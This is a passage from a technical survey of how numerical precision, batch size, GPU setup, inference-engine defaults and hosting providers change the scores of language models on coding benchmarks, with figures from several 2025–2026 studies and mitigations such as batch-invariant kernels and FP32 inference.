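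Saving outputs takes almost no effort. In EleutherAI's harness, `--log_samples` stores every answer and `--limit` allows a small trial run first. The harness also reports a standard error by default. Szalontai and colleagues' checklist includes none of this. When a reviewer objected that they had not released their code or data, they replied that they had only used the public BigCode harness and so had no code or data of their own. Other researchers can rerun their tests, but without the outputs they cannot regrade the answers or find out why the quantized runs failed.

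### Which findings probably still apply

Mislabelled models and benchmark variants are at least as likely today, because naming mistakes don't depend on a model's capability. The length limit also still matters, although 2,048 tokens is far too low for a reasoning model, and the 19.45% average loss applies only to these models and this benchmark. Recommended templates should remain important for anyone running an open model, but the two CodeLlama models showed opposite results, so the size and even the direction of the effect are hard to predict.

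The quantization results are harder to generalize because all the models had at most 15 billion parameters, and the loss varied widely even among them. A larger benchmark would help separate such effects from chance. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Szauter and colleagues, 2026) later used language models to insert bugs into code, which can produce many more tasks than writing them by hand.

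The finding that numerical precision hardly matters is the least likely to carry over to reasoning models. The models tested here wrote short functions, with at most 2,048 tokens for the prompt and answer together. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before its answer, and a rounding error at any of them can change the tokens that follow.

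## Batch size, GPU type and rounding errors, 2025 to 2026

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice, the same model and prompt can produce a different program when a team uses a different GPU or sends a different number of requests at once. The cause is rounding error, which matters most for reasoning models because their answers are so long.

### From a rounding error to a different program

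A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token by multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The hardware keeps only a limited number of digits, so it may have to round after each addition. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04. The exact total is 10.28. If the machine works from left to right, it gets 10.04, rounds that to 10.0, and loses each of the other copies in the same way, so its total is 10.0. If it adds the first four numbers and the last four numbers separately, it gets 10.0 and 0.16, which add up to 10.16, and it rounds that to 10.2.

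Suppose this total is the score of the token `for`, and the token `numbers` scores 10.1. Summing left to right makes `numbers` the top token, while summing in two groups puts `for` on top. In the `has_close_elements` task, `for` might start a loop that compares every pair, and `numbers` might start a line that sorts the list so that the program only has to compare neighbours. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers continue as different programs. Both approaches can work, but the model may make a mistake in only one of them.

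BF16, the usual format for running language models, is coarse. It stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32, so the next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the machine adds the two small numbers first, but 1.0 if it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adds 0.0027. In FP32, both orders give about 1.0043. GPU software often keeps running totals in FP32 to limit these errors, but it still rounds the results to BF16 between layers.

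The errors are tiny, so they can change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different hardware setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In the first setup, the raw scores differed by about 0.125. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so for scores in that range, a single rounding step could close the gap.

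Two later papers confirm that changed tokens come from near-ties. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's predictions for texts processed alone and in a batch of 32. In one FP16 run, 62 of 32,640 predictions changed, all among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on a mathematics test. Of the 59 answers that differed, 30 diverged at a point where the top two tokens had exactly the same BF16 score.

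### How batch size and GPU type change the sums

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the number of requests affects a kernel's arithmetic. A large batch has enough work for each GPU core to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This is the same change as adding the eight numbers in two groups. The answer therefore depends on how many other requests are in the batch, but not on their content.

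Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the differences to parallel GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When its researchers repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. The order of operations used to compute a model's next token normally doesn't depend on which core finishes first, so the same requests in the same batches should produce the same answers on the same machine. On a shared server, however, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, which a user can't see or control.

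Batches also vary on a team's own machine. The batch size set in an evaluation script is often only a maximum, because inference engines add new requests as old ones finish, and the last few requests of a run share a small batch. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a user who runs a fixed set of prompts can make this scheduling repeatable by switching off one multiprocessing option. Switching it off does not help on a server that receives requests over a network.

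A different type of GPU may use different low-level instructions to multiply matrices, and these can add numbers in a different order. The software version also matters, because an update can replace a kernel.

Some changes in batch size have no effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, probably because the software used the same kernel for all three. The effect also depended on the length of the text. With 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any size they tried. With 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in a batch of 32. A team that tested only one length could wrongly conclude that batch size has no effect.

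### Measured effects on coding scores

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding on two or four NVIDIA GPUs, either L40S or A100, with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran all 12 combinations in each of BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of the 12 scores on LiveCodeBench-Easy, in percentage points.

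| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 2.31 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The scores correspond to a set of 182 problems, so 1.67 points is about three problems. The standard error from the choice of tasks is larger, at about 3.3 points for a model that solves 73% of them. Even so, a change of hardware alone can create or remove a typical gap between two similar models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 57 of the 206 problems in LiveCodeBench-Medium (27.7%) with a batch size of 16, and 66 (32.0%) with a batch size of 32. Both runs used the same prompt, format and two A100 GPUs.

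The 9% variation often quoted from this study is the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's BF16 scores on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so 9% is less than three questions. Across the same 12 setups, the largest standard deviation for any of the three LiveCodeBench sets is 2.31 points.

The text of the answers varied far more than the scores. On LiveCodeBench-Easy in BF16, each reasoning model gave at least two different answers to every problem across the 12 setups. The answers first differed after an average of 35 tokens for the Qwen-based model and 47 for the Llama-based one. The ordinary models' answers differed almost as early, after 47 and 54 tokens. Reasoning models' scores probably vary more because their text after that point is thousands of tokens longer, so a small difference has more chances to affect the final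 program.

The Qwen-based model's answers to the same LiveCodeBench-Easy problem also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 5,500 tokens in BF16 and 260 in FP32. Changing the batch size could therefore push an answer past the output limit, and the harness would then record a truncated program that the same model had finished at a different batch size.

Smaller batches, A100s and larger numbers of GPUs tended to make token probabilities slightly less stable, but the effect of GPU count was often reversed on the A100s. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the scores, and none of the three hardware settings was consistently the worst. A team therefore can't solve the reproducibility problem by choosing a particular batch size or GPU.

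The number format had a much clearer effect. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their test in each format, batching changed 320 of 32,640 predictions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. They also found that the smallest change in the gap between the top two scores was exactly 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected from BF16's three fewer bits of precision.

The BF16 rate of change is about 1% per token. If changes occurred independently, a 100-token answer would have about a 37% chance of staying the same, and a 1,000-token answer would have almost none. This estimate is rough because the figures come from a half-billion-parameter model reading ordinary prose. But it fits the early splits that Yuan and colleagues measured, and it shows why almost any long answer will change.

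A changed answer is often still correct, especially for a short function. Du and colleagues ran models on HumanEval in both BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text for only 26.2% of the tasks, but the pass-or-fail verdict was the same for 97.6%, or 160 of 164. The other four tasks could change the score by at most 2.4 points, and by less if gains and losses partly cancelled out. On grade-school mathematics, switching formats changed the verdict on 19% of the same model's answers.

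The HumanEval result agrees with the HumanEvalFix experiment, in which a switch between unquantized formats changed the totals only slightly.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab's solution keeps BF16 but adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kernels that do this are called batch-invariant. Three kinds of operation need new kernels: matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales the values inside the model), and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

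The software uses one matrix multiplication method for every batch size and never splits a sum just because the batch is small. This leaves some cores idle, and the laboratory's kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and computing each sum without splitting it would be very slow for a long text. The usual approach divides the text into as many equal parts as it takes to keep the GPU busy. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 tokens in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With parts of 256 tokens, the same text always becomes three full parts and one of 232, so the order of the additions stays the same.

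To test the kernels, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, they got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

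The experiment used one prompt and no programming tasks, so it does not measure the effect on a coding score. Fixing the order of the sums removed all the variation, which shows that batch size caused it in this setup.

Deterministic inference was slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal.

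### FP32, LayerCast and the deterministic modes

Evaluators now have two main ways to reduce the variation. They can use a more precise number format, which in most cases makes rounding errors too small to matter, or batch-invariant kernels, which keep the errors but make them repeatable.

Running everything in FP32 is the simplest option, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They developed LayerCast, a modification of vLLM that stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. This reduced memory use by 34% compared with full FP32. LayerCast still does the arithmetic in FP32, so it is probably at least as slow as full FP32.

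The next table shows how many problems DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved with each method. Each range covers six setups, which combine two or four A100 GPUs with three batch sizes.

| LiveCodeBench set | BF16 | FP32 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (182 problems) | 127–135 | 133–134 | 133–135 |
| Medium (206 problems) | 56–66 | 62–63 | 61–63 |
| Hard (123 problems) | 7–9 | 6–7 | 6–7 |

FP32 makes the scores nearly constant but does not guarantee identical answers. Across all 12 setups, including both GPU types, the two reasoning models still gave more than one answer to 11% and 13% of the Easy problems, and to 24% and 30% of the Hard ones.

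The makers of the main open inference engines have instead built on the batch-invariant approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang in the same month as the Thinking Machines Lab post. In its tests, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, while every prompt produced the same output every time in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two fastest attention kernels and 45% to 55% longer with a third. Because of this slowdown, LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

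Users turn on SGLang's deterministic inference mode with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. At launch, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a configuration for one such model.

In vLLM, the equivalent setting is `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as in beta and lists the models on which the developers have verified it, from small Qwen models to DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The guarantee holds only for the same hardware and vLLM version.

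| Method | What stays the same | Time compared with normal BF16 | Memory compared with normal BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Almost all scores, even with different GPUs and batch sizes | About double | About double |
| LayerCast | Almost as much as with FP32 | Probably at least as long as FP32 | About a third more (34% less than FP32) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Every token, at any batch size, on the same hardware and version | 62% longer in Thinking Machines Lab's prototype | Similar, since the format is the same |
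| SGLang's deterministic mode | Every token, at any batch size | 34% longer on average in September 2025 | Similar, since the format is the same |

These timings come from different models and workloads, so they are not a reliable way to compare the engines' speed. Even the slowdown from FP32 varies. Du and colleagues measured only a 38% increase in response time when they ran models in FP32 on an A10G, a smaller NVIDIA GPU.

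A deterministic mode is better than FP32 for a team repeating its own run exactly on the same machines. FP32 is more useful when a second team has different GPUs, because batch-invariant kernels do not remove the difference between an A100 and an L40S. Neither helps with a model behind a commercial API unless the provider offers it.

Two methods that need less computation are unsuitable for most evaluations. Du and colleagues recomputed only the model's last step in FP32, and only when the top two tokens were almost tied. On the A10G, this increased the share of identical BF16 and FP16 answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to leave larger gaps between its top two tokens. On grade-school mathematics, the share of answers that changed with batch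 size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 2.9 points. The training gave no benefit on the coding tasks in MBPP, and a benchmark of the retrained model would no longer measure the original one.

### How GPU memory limits the choice

GPU memory limits many teams' choice of batch size and number of GPUs. The memory has to hold the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for every token in the prompt and answer. Without this cache, the engine would have to process the whole text again for each new token.

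Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 GB in BF16 at two bytes each. For each token, the cache holds two sets of 1,024 numbers (8 groups of 128) in each of the model's 32 layers. That is 65,536 numbers, or 128 KiB in BF16. An answer of 32,768 tokens, the limit that Yuan and colleagues set for reasoning models, therefore needs 4 GiB of cache (about 4.3 GB).

Suppose the engine needs a tenth of the card's memory for other purposes. After loading the 16 GB of weights, a 24 GB card has 5.6 GB left, enough for one full-length answer. An 80 GB card has 56 GB left, enough for about 13. In FP32, both the weights and the cache take twice as much space. LayerCast's 34% saving suggests that it halves only the weights and keeps the cache in FP32.

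| Format | Full-length answers on a 24 GB card | Full-length answers on an 80 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 13 |
| LayerCast, with an FP32 cache | 0 | 6 |
| FP32 | The weights do not fit | 4 |

These estimates assume every answer reaches the length limit, and accounting for prompts would lower them slightly. Most answers are shorter, so an engine that assigns memory as the text grows can run more of them together. That number depends on how long the answers become, so the batch size may change during the evaluation.

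A short answer, limited to 2,048 tokens, needs only 256 MiB of memory, so the 24 GB card could process about 20 at once in BF16. The longer outputs of reasoning models therefore force teams with small GPUs to use smaller batches than teams with large GPUs. They also give rounding errors more chances to change the program.

The owner of a 24 GB card could add a second one and split the model between them. This would leave about 27 GB for the cache, enough for six full-length answers. The second card would therefore change the batch size as well as the number of GPUs, and the way the software splits the model might further change the order of the sums.

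### Why the number of GPUs does not always matter

Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the number of GPUs could change a score. On A100s with BF16 and a batch size of 16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 135 LiveCodeBench-Easy problems on two GPUs and 127 on four. Szalontai and colleagues, however, saw no effect from the number of GPUs on HumanEvalFix.

Yuan and colleagues used tensor parallelism, a way of dividing a model so that each GPU holds part of every layer. For some sums within a layer, each GPU computes a partial total, and the software then combines these totals. In the earlier example, one GPU adding all eight numbers would get 10.0, while two GPUs adding four numbers each would get a combined total of 10.2.

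The alternative is to place whole layers on different GPUs. The first GPU might compute layers 1 to 16 and pass the result to the second, which computes layers 17 to 32. Every sum stays on one GPU, so the order of its additions need not change. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that changing the number of GPUs in this arrangement does not affect the output.

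A likely explanation for the conflict is therefore that Szalontai and colleagues placed whole layers on different GPUs. Their other results support this inference. Their scores changed slightly between BF16, FP16 and FP32, so the answers were long enough for rounding errors to affect them. If extra GPUs had split the sums, at least a few repairs would probably have changed too. Running a complete copy of the model on each GPU would also explain the result, if the batch size on each GPU stayed the same.

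Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of sums only within one GPU, so they do not by themselves make output reproducible when a model is split across several GPUs. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode supported tensor parallelism on no more than two GPUs. With two, there are only two partial totals to add, and their order does not affect the rounded result. With four, the software also has to fix the order in which it combines the totals. vLLM's current mode does this, so batch size no longer affects the output of a four-GPU setup, although that output can still differ from the output on two GPUs.

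Zhang and colleagues developed kernels that remove this remaining difference. The kernels compute every sum as a fixed tree, adding neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, until one total is left. With eight partial results, one GPU can compute the whole tree, two GPUs can compute half each, or four can start with one pair each. The additions are the same in every case. The kernels produced identical output on one, two, four and eight GPUs.

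The evidence that this affects scores again comes from mathematics. On the 30 questions of AIME'24, changing only the number of GPUs under tensor parallelism changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than 4%, which is little more than one question. The eight-problem difference on LiveCodeBench-Easy is better evidence for coding, although it is the largest difference among the three batch sizes.

### Exact replay and representative scores

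Deterministic inference lets developers replay an evaluation exactly, so they can reproduce and examine a failed task or check that an update to the harness has left every answer unchanged. Readers with the same hardware and software can also verify that a published score came from the stated settings. For an agent, exact replay also requires the tools and environment to return the same results each time.

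A repeatable score may still be unusually high or low. On LiveCodeBench-Medium, the six BF16 scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on A100s averaged 28.9%. A team that always used two A100s and a batch size of 32 would have reported 32.0%, and would have got that score every time if it had made the setup perfectly repeatable. Batch-invariant kernels also use just one of many reasonable orders for adding the numbers, and that order is no more representative than the others.

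FP32 has the same limitation. Its smaller rounding errors bring answers closer to what exact arithmetic would give, but each task still contributes only one answer. When two tokens are almost tied, a model running in FP32 consistently outputs the one slightly ahead, even if the other would have led to a better program.

Determinism also does little to make a comparison between two prompts more reliable. Even a small change in wording alters the scores of all the tokens that follow, so it can reverse near-ties throughout the benchmark. If the model solves three more problems with the new prompt, the increase will be repeatable but may still be due to chance. The same applies to a comparison between two models. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.67 points from rounding alone, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Fixing the order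 of the sums hides this uncertainty because every run gives the same result.

Sampling several answers per task and averaging the results gives a more representative score than a single greedy run. Yuan and colleagues recommend this to anyone with enough computing power, and suggest FP32 for those who can do only one greedy run. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's greedy scores in BF16 had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across six A100 setups. When the team instead sampled 64 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of the average was 0.4 points. Greedy decoding in FP32 scored 43.3% in all six setups, well below the sampled averages of 54% to 55%. Most of that gap probably comes from greedy decoding itself, since the greedy BF16 scores averaged only 45.6%.

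Teams can use sampling and still replay each answer exactly. Both vLLM and SGLang accept a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. In deterministic mode, a team can generate 20 different answers to each task with 20 seeds and later reproduce them all. But if this mode takes 34% longer, the team could generate almost 27 answers in normal mode in the same computing time. For a team that mainly wants a precise score, the extra answers are more useful than exact replay.

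## Inference engines and hosted models, 2025 to 2026

In deterministic mode, an inference engine produces the same output when a run is repeated, but two engines can still produce different outputs from the same weights. One reason is that they round differently. Another is that some engines add tokens to the prompt or change the decoding rule by default, which a user who has set the temperature to 0 may never notice.

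### Six ways to run the same weights

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, a tool for running models on a personal computer. They used Hugging Face's standard library, transformers, as the reference. All runs used one NVIDIA H100 GPU, FP16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. They applied each model's chat template themselves, so an engine's own copy could not affect the prompt. They ran each combination with twelve random seeds.

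The coding test was LiveCodeBench v6.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in percentage points | Gap in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.1% (Ollama) | 32.3% (vLLM) | 3.19 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% (Ollama) | 18.3% (more than one engine) | 5.14 | 9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.6% (LMDeploy) | 39.1% (vLLM) | 2.57 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 19.4% (Ollama) | 25.1% (vLLM) | 5.71 | 10 |
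| Qwen3 Thinking 30B (reasoning) | 56.0% (Ollama) | 61.7% (transformers) | 5.71 | 10 |

The last column assumes 175 problems because Pape and colleagues evidently used only those added in the latest release of the benchmark. EvalScope counts 1,055 problems in that release, 175 more than in the fifth, and every score that stayed the same across the twelve seeds is a multiple of 1/175. The fractions come from averaging runs with different scores.

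Rounding explains some of these gaps. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, changing only the batch size moved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by nine problems, so its ten-problem gap here is not surprising. A difference in setup is more likely than rounding when one engine's score is far from a tight group, as Ollama's is for two models. Llama 3.1 8B solved 23 problems on Ollama but 31 or 32 on transformers, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and SGLang. Qwen3 Thinking 30B solved 98 on Ollama and about 106 to 108 on transformers, SGLang, LMDeploy and vLLM.

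None of these gaps changed the order of the five models on LiveCodeBench. The order would have been the same even if each model had run on a different engine, but only narrowly, since DeepSeek's model solved 34 problems on its worst engine and Llama solved 32 on its best. On a multiple-choice science test, switching from transformers to LMDeploy reversed the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

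The study's headline difference of 16.6 percentage points comes from GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% on GSM8K with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama.

### Defaults that change the prompt or the decoding

Pape and colleagues traced most of that 16.6-point gap to two defaults in Ollama. One was adding a beginning-of-sequence token to the front of the prompt. The templates for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's model already include this token, but Ollama added another even with its `raw` option on, which should pass the text to the model unchanged. LMDeploy also added a second token for DeepSeek's model. The Qwen3 4B template has no such token, and that model was unaffected.

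The other default was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. The engine usually divides a positive score by the penalty. Suppose a program already uses the variable `numbers`, and the model's raw scores for the next token are 20 for `numbers` and 19 for `nums`. The penalty reduces the score of `numbers` to 18.2, so the engine writes `nums`, which the program has never defined. Greedy decoding does not prevent this, because it picks the highest score after the penalty.

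Repeated runs on one engine can't reveal the extra token or the penalty. Changing the seed or using batch-invariant kernels wouldn't remove them either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.14% on LiveCodeBench in all twelve Ollama runs, so a team that used only Ollama would have measured a standard deviation of zero and taken the score to be very reliable. To find such a default, a team has to inspect the exact tokens and settings the engine uses, or run some of the tasks on a second engine.

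### Optimizations that change the rounding

Other differences come from features that make engines fast. Prefix caching stores the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. The engine then processes the rest of the prompt separately, which can change the order of the additions, so a server may process a prompt differently the second time it receives it. CUDA graphs record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it as one unit, which saves the time of launching each operation separately. Switching them on or off can also change the results slightly.

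LMDeploy also handled ties differently. When two tokens have exactly the same score, PyTorch, which transformers runs on, picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. In LMDeploy, the choice depends on which parallel GPU thread finishes first. This is unusual in inference software and may be why some of LMDeploy's scores varied between seeds at a batch size of one, although some of vLLM's did too.

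To measure the effect of each cause, the team changed one feature at a time and reran GSM8K (1,319 questions) and the science test GPQA (198 questions). The table gives score changes in percentage points. "DeepSeek" stands for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Change | Engine and model | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra token | Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| | Ollama, DeepSeek | +7.35 | +2.02 |
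| | LMDeploy, DeepSeek | +4.70 | 0 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| | Ollama, DeepSeek | +11.67 | +1.52 |
| | Ollama, Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 |
| Turn off prefix caching | Four engines, three models | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | vLLM and SGLang, three models | 0 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy, three models | −0.45 to about +0.1 | −3.54 to 0 |

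Correcting a default either raised the score or left it unchanged. The numerical changes went in both directions, and the largest, 3.54 points on GPQA, amounts to only seven questions. For DeepSeek's model on Ollama, the gains from the two corrections add up to 19.0 points on GSM8K, more than the gap, so their effects must overlap. The team did not report a run with both corrections.

Once differences in default settings are removed, the engines produce nearly the same scores on GSM8K, the larger test. DeepSeek's model scored between 78.24% and 78.47% with transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang, vLLM and the corrected LMDeploy, a difference of three questions. Its LiveCodeBench scores varied much more, probably because the coding answers are longer. Even without Ollama and LMDeploy, they ranged from 36 problems solved on transformers to 44 on vLLM.

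None of these tests of individual causes used programming tasks, so the explanation for the low coding scores on Ollama is an inference. A repetition penalty could well harm code, which has to repeat variable names and punctuation. But Qwen3 30B solved 68 LiveCodeBench problems on Ollama, more than on llama.cpp, SGLang or LMDeploy, so the penalty may not lower every model's score equally.

The results are also specific to the software versions tested, including vLLM 0.10.2 and SGLang 0.5.2. vLLM had reached version 0.31.0 by late 2026, and any of these defaults may have changed. On GSM8K, however, the difference between engines persisted on NVIDIA L40 GPUs as well as the H100, and at a temperature of 0.7 as well as with greedy decoding.

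### How often papers identify the engine

Readers can correct for an engine's defaults only if they know which engine the authors used. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. They collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to pick out 9,018 papers in which the authors had run open-weight text models, and to search those papers for the name of the engine and a link to the code.

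Three quarters of the 9,018 papers linked to code or a project page. The team could inspect those with ordinary GitHub repositories:

- 3,860 repositories had a file describing the software environment, such as a list of required packages.
- 1,778 had code but no such file.
- 460 were deleted, empty or without source code. In 180 of these cases, the paper itself named the engine.

Another 2,257 papers had no code link, and 820 of them (36%) named the engine in the text. In total, 4,860 papers (54%) either had an environment file or were among the 1,000 that named the engine but had no usable code, while 1,717 (19%) neither named the engine nor linked to working code.

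The 54% is a rough estimate. It leaves out 663 projects outside ordinary GitHub repositories, which the team did not inspect, and any engine named in a paper whose repository had no environment file. But a package list may include several engines or omit version numbers. The language model also made mistakes. In a manual check of 50 papers at each stage, the researchers agreed with it on relevance in 88% of cases, on code links in 96% and on engine names in 94%. Even a perfect package list would not show whether a repetition penalty was on, so the share of papers that a reader could reproduce exactly is lower than 54%.

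### The same open model from different providers

Many evaluators rent access to open models from a hosting company, or provider, instead of running the models themselves. The provider chooses the engine, hardware and number format, and a router such as OpenRouter may send each request to a different provider.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) comes closest to a coding test across providers. It measured 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, an open general-purpose model from OpenAI. HumanEval+ scores ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%, a gap of about nine tasks out of 164. This gap is weak evidence that the services really differ. If each score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 19 identical services would typically show a range of about 5.5 points.

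The paper also gives the largest gap on a mathematics test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. Its explanation for the lower scores, that providers compressed the model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, is doubtful. According to the configuration in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, most of gpt-oss-120B's weights are in a 4-bit format to begin with.

The evidence is stronger for tool calls, the structured messages an agent sends to run a command or edit a file. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, received complaints that Kimi K2 handled tool calls badly on other companies' servers. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a set of 4,000 requests to each provider and checks whether the model calls a tool when the official service does, and whether the call has the required format. These are some of its results from a test of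 the September version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025.

| Service | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% |

Compression by the providers cannot fully explain the faulty tool calls, because the standard vLLM and SGLang engines also produced many of them. Moonshot AI recommends that providers block any token that would break the required output format. Its own API also renames the identifiers of earlier tool calls before the model receives them, so a test of "Kimi K2" through that API includes software that is not part of the downloadable model. The model's files also caused some of the errors, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download a later version of the chat template, published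 under the same model name.

Moonshot sells the service it uses as the standard, so it has an interest in showing competitors' faults. The format check is still objective, since anyone can test whether a call fits its declared format, and half of the requests are public. The comparison of when a model calls a tool is less exact, because repeated runs of the official API for this version of Kimi K2 agreed with each other only about 84% of the time by the verifier's measure. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%, and Nebius scored 50.6%.

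A malformed call can make a coding agent lose a turn or abandon a correct plan, but Moonshot's figures do not measure how many tasks fail as a result. A later version of its verifier includes SWE-bench, but according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that part is not public because it depends on the company's sandbox. The same page attributes many reports of odd benchmark scores to users' decoding settings. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, so evaluators can't use greedy decoding there.

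Artificial Analysis (2026) found similar faults in independent tests in August 2026, which compared providers with its own reference installation of each model. The tests covered tool calling, academic questions and long documents, but not programming. Some providers of GLM-5.2 set low output limits that cut its reasoning short, and those with the lowest limits got at most half the reference score on the academic questions. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so a large loss is not inevitable.

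Epoch AI found provider choice to be the largest source of variation for open models. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA with two providers and below 40% with two others. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so part of that gap reflects overloaded servers. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b from OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

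Choosing one provider does not make the output repeatable. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, asked eight models on OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within providers. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly repeatable. The criterion is strict, since a sentence fails if one label in 100 differs. Classifying sentences is also unlike writing programs, but programs are much longer than labels, so their text is unlikely to be more stable.

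### Undisclosed changes to closed models

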